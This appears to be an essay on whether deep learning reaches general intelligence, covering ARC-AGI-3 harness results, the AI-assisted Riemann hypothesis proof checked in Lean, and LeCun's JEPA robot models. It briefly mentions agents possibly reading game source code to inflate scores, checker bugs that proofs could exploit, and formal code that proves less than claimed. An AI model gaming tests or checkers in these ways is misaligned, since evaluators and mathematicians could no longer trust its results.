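The harness that OpenAI criticised in July discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 grids, while one of the Astra games that ARC Prize describes ran past frame 700.

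OpenAI's own set-up kept the model's reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions. The model then spent less time thinking before each action, followed more coherent strategies, and scored roughly three times as high while writing about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. The table gives each model's best score in each kind of set-up. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the public games, come from OpenAI, those for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize, and those for the other two models from Faisal.

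| Model | Basic or standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% for the standard harness at the highest setting. The standard run also cost more, at about $26,100 compared with $23,500.

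Chollet accepted this kind of help within limits. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost. That limit seems right. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it is odd to compare them with a model whose reasoning is erased after every move. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies on equal terms, and Claude Fable 5.2 led on it in December with 81.2%.

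Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with this harness, compared with 13.3% on the same public games with the official one. The higher score is slightly inflated, because when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

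The strongest models seem to need less of this help. *Kepler* (2026) cites a run in which Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, scored 96.2% on the public games with only an 11-line prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same setup. So the model still matters a lot, and a low score in one harness is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### Fewer actions than a person

With the adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, on average. To set that baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. It had expected people to use fewer actions than machines even after machines could complete the games, since a machine might need far more moves to discover the rules. Brute-force methods do need far more, but ARC Prize found that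 once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

This is strong evidence that Astra can infer the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few observations. A system that could only repeat moves from past games would waste many actions in a new one.

But the test counts only the experience a player gains during the game. Like system B in the example above, Astra had an enormous amount of earlier training, some of which may have resembled these games. People also have a lifetime of experience, which for many includes video games, but they have read far less text than a language model is trained on. So Astra's result doesn't show that it is more intelligent than people by Chollet's full measure, which counts everything the system knew at the start.

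Thinking between actions also doesn't lower the score. Astra could reason at length before each move, while the human testers attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or roughly ten minutes each. The testers earned an extra $5 for each game they completed, however many actions it took, so they had little reason to stop and plan. Although OpenAI says that models aren't told how the test is scored either, some of Astra's advantage may come from thinking longer before each move rather than from learning faster.

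Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts. Most of that fee pays for the tester's time, though, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses in a whole session would cost 0.6 cents as electricity. Neither comparison is a good measure of learning ability, and the price of reaching a given score has been falling quickly.

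### Contamination and practice

Contamination means that a model has already seen the test, or something very similar. ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that a Gemini model, given only grids of digits, used the correct ARC colour for each digit in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colours. The model had evidently learned about ARC during training.

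In the public games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent that can search the computer it runs on might also find a game's source code and read the rules. *Kepler* checks the logs for suspicious file access, but this check cannot detect access that was never logged. Results such as the 96.2% for Claude Code and the 95.35% from Zeng and colleagues' harness are therefore less reliable than results on hidden games.

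Prior exposure to the actual test puzzles is a poor explanation for the contest scores, including the 91.25%, because contestants' systems run without internet access on puzzles that ARC Prize has kept private.

Practice on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. Frieder's system includes weights trained by reinforcement learning on recorded attempts. Every hidden puzzle has a new rule, but designers build the rules from a limited stock of concepts. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, says that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also appears in its training puzzles. In 2019 Chollet warned that winning contest entries are often too specialised to work on real versions of the problem.

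Practice like this can produce real but narrow generalisation, as in Lake and Baroni's network, which could often use new words but could not learn "repeat nine times". Nobody has shown where the limits are for the ARC contest winners. Some evidence suggests that general-purpose models have wider ability. *Kepler* reports that Prime Agent, a harness for general coding, scored about 95% on ARC-AGI-3 in each of three runs with Claude Opus 5, at an estimated cost of $944 to $1,288.

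The high scores can't establish general intelligence, but they do refute some specific claims about what deep learning can't do. Systems built on trained networks can infer a new rule from three examples, and they can find out what an unfamiliar game requires by playing it.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal writes that it will test an "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The organisers think that AI systems can now work exhaustively through an open problem once somebody has stated it formally, as the systems did with several mathematical conjectures in 2026. The organisers want to know whether a system can also come up with the new idea.

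Testing AI on invention would be a change of principle. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-2, it described AGI as the point at which nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Most people find it hard to invent anything important. Unless the new tasks call for small inventions of the kind people make every day, such as an improvised tool or a new game for bored children, failing them would not distinguish AI from most people.

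Scoring will be difficult too. An ARC grid has one right answer, which the designers know in advance. If they know the best answer to an invention task, a system only has to rediscover it. If they don't, someone has to judge whether an unexpected answer is any good. ARC Prize had released no official material on the new test when Case and Danger described it, so it's too early to say how the foundation will deal with this.

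ARC Prize openly releases a harder test whenever systems pass the current one, which some critics will see as moving the goalposts. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Replacing the tests is a reasonable way to find weaknesses in current systems, but it also means that no version can settle whether deep learning leads to general intelligence.

### Is a network that writes programs still deep learning?

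In Frieder's system, a neural network writes a program and an ordinary interpreter runs it. The system is therefore neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit symbols, programs or logic. Marcus, who had recommended such hybrids for decades, argued in a 2025 essay that o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which could both use a code interpreter, had vindicated neurosymbolic AI. An interpreter does make up for a real weakness of language models, which made mistakes on long versions of the Tower of Hanoi.

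Defenders of deep learning reply that a trained network produces the symbols. People wrote the rules of MYCIN and the facts in Cyc, but the network writes the programs that solve ARC puzzles in Frieder's system, and the interpreter has nothing built in for grids. The network identifies the objects, selects a rule to try and revises it if it fails. If access to an interpreter is enough to make a system symbolic, the label covers most commercial AI products and explains little about why they work.

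Two results suggest that an interpreter is not essential even for tasks like these. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman replaced the Python programs of an earlier system with instructions in English. Grok 4 wrote 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. If none worked on the examples, the system revised the best five separately and then combined the best ideas. Since no interpreter can run English, a language model had to carry out the instructions as well as write them.

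The other result, Astra's 99.9%, came from the model with its memory features; ARC Prize tested it with a code sandbox in a separate experiment. Yet Astra's notes were full of symbols. For one game it invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stood for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In the sandbox experiment, it wrote four programs for a maze game with guards: one to find routes, one for combat, one for moving patrols and one to check its predictions against the actual game.

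Some systems use only one of the two approaches. AlexNot, built by Case and Danger, has no neural network. It searches for a short program that explains a puzzle's examples with few errors, varying candidate programs and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes another such system, FairlySymbolic, which spends up to 64 minutes on each puzzle. Other systems use only neural networks, and two small ones won ARC Prize paper awards in 2025. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, improves its answer over repeated passes, and CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Faisal also mentions a network of 76 million parameters from the 2026 contest.

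| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic | not given | 13.33% |
| FairlySymbolic | Symbolic | 27.5% | not given |
| CompressARC | Network | 20–34% | about 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | Network | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Network | about 45% | about 8% |
| 76-million-parameter model | Network | not given | 35.69% |
| AlexNot with NVIDIA's 2025 winner | Both | not given | 31.53% |

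The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. But AlexNot, a symbolic program, can solve some unfamiliar puzzles for about $0.000035 each. The small networks can also solve some without reading any text or writing any code, which is surprising given how few examples each puzzle has. Adding AlexNot to NVIDIA's network, which had scored 24.03% in the 2025 contest, produced a higher score than either had achieved alone. That supports Marcus's view that the two approaches have different strengths.

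These results don't justify a return to the older kind of symbolic AI. Two people who knew what ARC puzzles are like wrote AlexNot's pattern-matchers with help from Claude, so the pattern-matchers are what Chollet calls priors. FairlySymbolic does poorly on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules combine in more complicated ways. Case and Danger say they don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic methods.

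Marcus was right that explicit symbols would be valuable, and researchers who expected larger networks to make them unnecessary have so far been wrong. But Marcus also wanted designers to build symbolic machinery into AI systems, and Astra wrote its own notation without such machinery. LeCun and Browning said the real disagreement was whether symbolic reasoning has to be built in or can be learned. On ARC, the best systems learned most of it. When they use an interpreter, it is a tool that people built for other purposes, and the systems learned to use it in training.

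## The mathematical proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems also solved mathematical problems whose answers, unlike those of ARC puzzles, nobody knew beforehand, including the most famous of all, the Riemann hypothesis. These proofs are hard to explain if deep learning only recognises patterns. Sceptics reply that an expert guided the best-known proof, that nobody fully understands it yet, and that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers.

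### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how much the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and near a large number x, about one in every ln x numbers is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by imagining a lottery in which each number x is prime with probability 1/ln x. According to the hypothesis, the true number of primes up to n differs from the lottery's average by at most about √n times a factor that grows very slowly.

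On average, the lottery would give about 78,630 primes up to one million. The true number is 78,498. The difference is about 130, well below √n, which is 1,000. But the hypothesis covers every n, so no amount of counting could prove it.

Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of this function lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Zeros further to the right would mean larger errors in estimates of the number of primes up to n. For example, a zero with a real part of 7/8 would produce errors of roughly n^(7/8).

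In August, Claude made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, but Howlett stressed in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was still open. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that no non-trivial zero is more than 3/8 from the critical line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof.

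### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a full proof in a four-page note. Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Alpöge obtained the proof from an unreleased model by "judicious and patient prompting".

Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of the note in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the work towards a setting in which the full problem resembled the simple one. Claude then took the lead, and near the end, Alpöge wrote, it "far outpaced me". His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks.

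The proof adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, which is how many times over a function equals zero at a point. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity two at 3. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity, but Alpöge and Claude found one in chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

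*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into three stages:

1. Theta lifts and other tools show that certain sums over the primes never rise much above √x across long ranges of x.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push those sums above this limit somewhere in the ranges, so no such zero exists.
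3. Zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage.

### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). The release probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

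Lean's home page gives a short example proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. If n is prime, it is its own prime factor. If not, some number k between 1 and n divides it. By the same theorem, k has a prime factor, which also divides n. For 12, k could be 4, whose prime factor 2 also divides 12.

Lean lets the proof use the theorem it is proving because k is smaller than n, so the process has to stop and the argument is not circular. If the author forgot to show that k is smaller, Lean would reject the proof. A small program called the kernel checks only whether each step follows fixed logical rules. Fluent writing can lead a human reader to miss a gap in an argument, but a language model cannot use it to make the kernel accept a flawed proof.

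A rival proof shows how many errors can go unnoticed in prose. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page manuscript without AI, and by his own account it was far from ready. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and a crucial step that was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which meant the manuscript had assumed what it set out to prove.

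A proof checked in Lean can still mislead people who don't check what it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempt to prove it. A careless definition that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is more dangerous. Xena therefore lists four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof, and the Lean community answered all four for the Riemann hypothesis within a day.

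| What could be wrong | How the community checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not really the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
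| The proof exploits a fault in the checker | Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

The table follows the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which expresses full confidence in the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the formal statement the year before, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Claude.

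Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumption added as an extra axiom.

Faults in the kernel were a more realistic worry. Aaronson notes that past bugs had allowed proofs that 0 = 1. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response to two rounds of bugs in August, which included a new checker called con-leche. The checker comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Breitner, who supervised the project, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs unless someone asked it to.

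Claude wrote con-leche, but the verification did not rely only on Claude's software. The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and other people's checkers also accepted the Riemann proof. One of them, nanoda, checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

### Results with less human guidance

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Mowshowitz had reported in an earlier article, *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), that the company gave the model about 4,000 open math problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to Retraction Watch, the manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, about 9% of the 4,000.

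Xena reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without code because of a sign error. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which stretch, rotate or similarly transform a space while keeping the origin fixed. When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Every linear operator on a complex space of finite dimension greater than one has an invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space.

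The question was whether this is also true of bounded operators on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. Mathematicians had built counterexamples on some other infinite-dimensional spaces decades earlier, but not on this one. Claude's paper gives one, which proves that the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer checkers.

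Companies choose which of their own results to announce. A test by First Proof (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI on research mathematics, avoids this selection bias. In its third batch, five systems attempted the same ten problems from fields such as topology, statistics and dynamics. Each problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages, and First Proof published the problems and solutions after the test. Each system had 24 hours and no human input.

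Thirty experts then met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the answers, without knowing which system had written them. They judged correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. A bad answer could score below zero, so bluffing would score worse than leaving the problem blank.

GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra, solved nine for $1,888. In the previous batch, each solved two fewer problems and cost more. ProofCouncil's two additional solutions therefore cost about $926 each, compared with about $5 for each of Astra's seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. But a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every answer.

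### What pattern recognition would have to explain

If a network chose each step only because it resembled steps in past proofs, the result would look like a proof, but nothing would make it valid. Using Lean to reject the bad guesses wouldn't be enough, because there are far too many possible guesses. A proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. Checking each step separately doesn't solve the problem, since most valid steps lead nowhere. Lean would accept a million correct lines about even numbers that made no progress toward the Riemann hypothesis. Something has to pick out the promising steps. Newell and Simon used rules of thumb for this, and here the network does it.

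First Proof's costs are also evidence against the idea that the answers came mainly from blind guessing. The Kimi system solved nothing, even though its budget was more than fifty times Astra's.

A more modest version of the narrow view, that the systems recombine known techniques, is partly true. The Riemann proof derives from Stepanov's argument and, as Naskręcki's guide shows, uses established tools such as theta lifts and Galois representations. But mathematicians also build most proofs from existing tools, so recombination that can settle a question open for 167 years does not separate narrow systems from intelligent people.

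Companies might also have picked famous problems that happened to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, thinks this suspicion is reasonable for earlier results. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the suspicion doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named a proof of it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

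### Whether AI needs an expert guide

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who did far more than type in the problem and wait.

Marcus is right about how the work was done, and may be right that Claude would have failed without Alpöge. Nobody has reported giving the same model the problem without him. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) wrote, "I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement", and could not tell how much of it came from Alpöge's skill and how much from better models and more computing power.

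The other results show, however, that AI does not always need an expert guide to do mathematics. First Proof allowed no human input, and OpenAI mostly used single prompts. People still chose those problems and stated them precisely, so the results provide little evidence about the invention gap that ARC Prize wants to measure. But the best systems can often solve a clearly stated problem without further help.

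Marcus also argues that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed a guide. Needing a guide is a fair reason not to call Claude AGI, but it is not evidence that Claude only matches patterns. Most doctoral students need a supervisor to steer them towards a promising approach, and their proofs still take reasoning.

He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a special-purpose use of brute force that did not generalise. The comparison is weak on both counts. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved research problems for First Proof and learned nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3. And a five-page counterexample, or seven solutions for $36, doesn't look like brute force.

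On 22 November Marcus also said that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof. Eight days later McBurnett reported that the company Axiom had extended the method to the same question for whole families of number systems. An extension by other people within ten days suggests that the method is more than a one-off trick, though Axiom's result still depends on three published theorems that the company has not checked in Lean.

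Marcus counts Lean as symbolic AI, so he sees the proof as another success for hybrids. As with the ARC puzzles, there is an argument about which part of the hybrid deserves credit. But the networks don't depend on Lean for every result. People, not Lean, graded the entries to First Proof, and more than half of OpenAI's manuscripts had no Lean code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are prominent users of Lean, judge in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally".

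### Proof without understanding

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. It gives them a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because they can in principle follow the argument themselves. A formal proof makes every step explicit, and a machine can check it even if no one understands the ideas.

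Many mathematicians share the complaint. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute is withholding its $1 million prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

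The number theorist Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He argued that in the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but that this is no longer true. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in a vast library, so that everyone else can now try to read it.

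That reply is convincing as far as publication goes. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University takes much the same view in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, an Associated Press report by Golden (2026). He did not yet understand the proof, but he thought that a proof that passed the computer's check would very probably satisfy him too, once he had studied it.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic soon rewrote the proof for readers with Claude, in about 300,000 lines, or 76,000 in a compact edition. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same theorems. He also wrote a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems, but the guide relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to explain the ideas in their own terms.

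De Toffoli and Duede's objection therefore somewhat weakens the claim that AI has advanced human understanding of the primes, but it doesn't support the view that the network only recognises patterns. An argument can be valid before anyone understands it, and similarity to examples can't explain how a system produced a valid argument this difficult. The objection also applies only to this proof. Experts have explained October's weaker result on the zeros, and a five-page paper is short enough for a specialist to read in full.

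### Fields without a checker

Marcus makes a better point about verification. Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean and its library of more than two million lines of code, which hundreds of people built over several years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing equivalent. Marcus quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return.

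A checker helps in two ways. During reinforcement learning, it scores the model's attempts, so developers can train on far more problems than people could mark. After training, it separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model offers 4,000 answers and 400 of them are right. Reviewers who miss 5% of the wrong answers would accept 180 of them along with the 400 right ones, so almost a third of the accepted answers would be wrong. A reliable checker would accept only the 400. A model that is usually wrong can therefore be very valuable in mathematics but close to useless in a field where checking is slow or unreliable.

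GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten research problems but fell short at Epoch AI's everyday work, such as designing graphics. Many people would find designing a chart much easier than proving a new theorem in topology. The order is reversed for Astra, as Marcus's argument predicts.

A similar gap appears within mathematics, between the correctness of AI proofs and the quality of their writing. First Proof's reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten answers were correct and seven had adequate citations, but a third received negative average scores, and exposition was generally weak. Correctness has a definite standard, while good exposition depends on what a reader already knows and finds difficult. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao, who calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial points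 and rush past the interesting ones.

But success does carry over to some extent to work that no program can check the way Lean checks a proof. First Proof found that the leading models cite earlier work substantially better than before. Astra's solutions to First Proof's problems also had to persuade human experts. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, whose freelance projects people have to judge, have risen sharply. These results don't show whether training in mathematics caused the improvements elsewhere, because developers train their models on many other things at the same time.

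Defenders of the narrow view now have to give up the claim that trained networks can handle only cases close to their training examples. They can still argue that networks become this capable only where something can score their attempts easily and reliably. That would be a serious limit, since much of what people do has no such score. It would also be less permanent than the limit critics had in mind in 2018, because it would shrink whenever someone found a better way to check a kind of work.

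Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. Some parts of that research are easy to test, such as whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher, but others are not. For example, a code checker would not have caught Astra's misreading of its own failed runs at Epoch AI.

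## Learning from the physical world and from experience

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think language models will fall short of general intelligence because the models learn from text instead of from the world. A computer can check a proof without interacting with the outside world, but a robot has to handle objects that slip and roll, and someone who runs a business has to deal with customers who may never reply. LeCun wants systems to learn from video, and Sutton wants a system to learn from the results of its own actions.

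### LeCun's case against text

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 after about 12 years. Kahn reports that LeCun left partly because Meta was concentrating on language models. His new company in Paris, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), aims to build systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that investors including Nvidia and Samsung put $1.03 billion into the company in March 2026, when it was less than three months old.

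LeCun thinks people overrate language models by mistaking skill with words for intelligence. Such systems "fool us into thinking they are smart", he said in a lecture at Brown University (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He also thinks text carries too little information about the world. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the biggest language model has from text.

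In talks, LeCun usually makes roughly this comparison between a child's visual input and a large language model's training text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and if each carries one byte per second, the child has received about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Reading that text for eight hours a day would take around half a million years. LeCun has sometimes allowed ten bytes per second for each fibre, which would mean the child had received far more data than the model.

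The comparison shows that text is not the only large source of data, but a byte count is a poor measure of what anyone can learn. Most of what the eye sends is nearly the same as what it sent a moment before, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation. Blind children also grow up intelligent without any visual data. LeCun says they learn through touch instead, but his calculation counts only data from the optic nerves.

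### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Predicting video is harder than predicting text partly because a language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no network can list every possible next frame. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network that must output one value per pixel and is trained to reduce squared error does best by drawing a faint ball in both places. It also has to use capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

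LeCun's alternative, which he set out in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a summary of what is missing instead of the picture itself. The video version learns in five steps:

1. A program cuts a short video into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, their representations.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks. It outputs a guess at the representations of the hidden blocks.
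4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole video and supplies the target representations.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the guesses closer to the targets.

If the guess for one block is (0.2, 0.9) and the target is (0.5, 0.7), the error is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The error is calculated only from these numbers, so the encoder can lower it by leaving out whatever is unpredictable. It can record the presence of the tree and the motion of the ball, and ignore the leaves.

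This freedom creates a problem called collapse. An encoder that gave every block the representation (0, 0) would make every prediction correct but learn nothing. The copy in step 4 helps to prevent this. Its weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights, and gradient descent does not adjust them directly, so training cannot simply move the targets towards the guesses. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes another common remedy, which is to add a penalty for collapsed representations.

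A standard JEPA also outputs a single prediction, so it cannot represent both directions the ball might go. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version that represents several possible futures, but so far only theory and toy experiments support that version.

### Robots that plan with a learned model

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented test of the idea. The team, which was based at Meta and included LeCun, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then fixed its weights and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video from a robot arm. Given the current frame, the arm's position and a movement, this predictor outputs the representation of the next frame.

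To make the robot pick up a cup, the researchers show it a photograph of the arm holding the cup. The program encodes the photograph, samples 800 possible movements, and predicts the result of each. It keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new ones around them, and repeats this ten times. The arm carries out the best movement, the camera takes another picture, and the program plans again.

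The team tested V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The arm grasped a cup 65% of the time and a box 25%. With Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, it grasped the cup 15% of the time and never grasped the box. In a harder test, V-JEPA 2 moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts, but the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, which reduced the planning it had to do. They also manually tried several camera positions before they found one that worked.

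The comparison with pixel prediction favoured LeCun's approach. Planning each movement took four minutes with Cosmos, a model that generates video, and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos never completed the cup-moving task.

Even so, V-JEPA 2 complicates the argument about the child. It was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, yet most four-year-olds are better at picking up a box. The child sees more sharply and with two eyes, but the bigger difference is probably that the child has spent those years grabbing, dropping and throwing things.

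A larger successor does better at some tasks. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. This time the robot received only one photograph, of the finished task. The researchers also ran two vision-language-action models, which take written instructions and output movements.

| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
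|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

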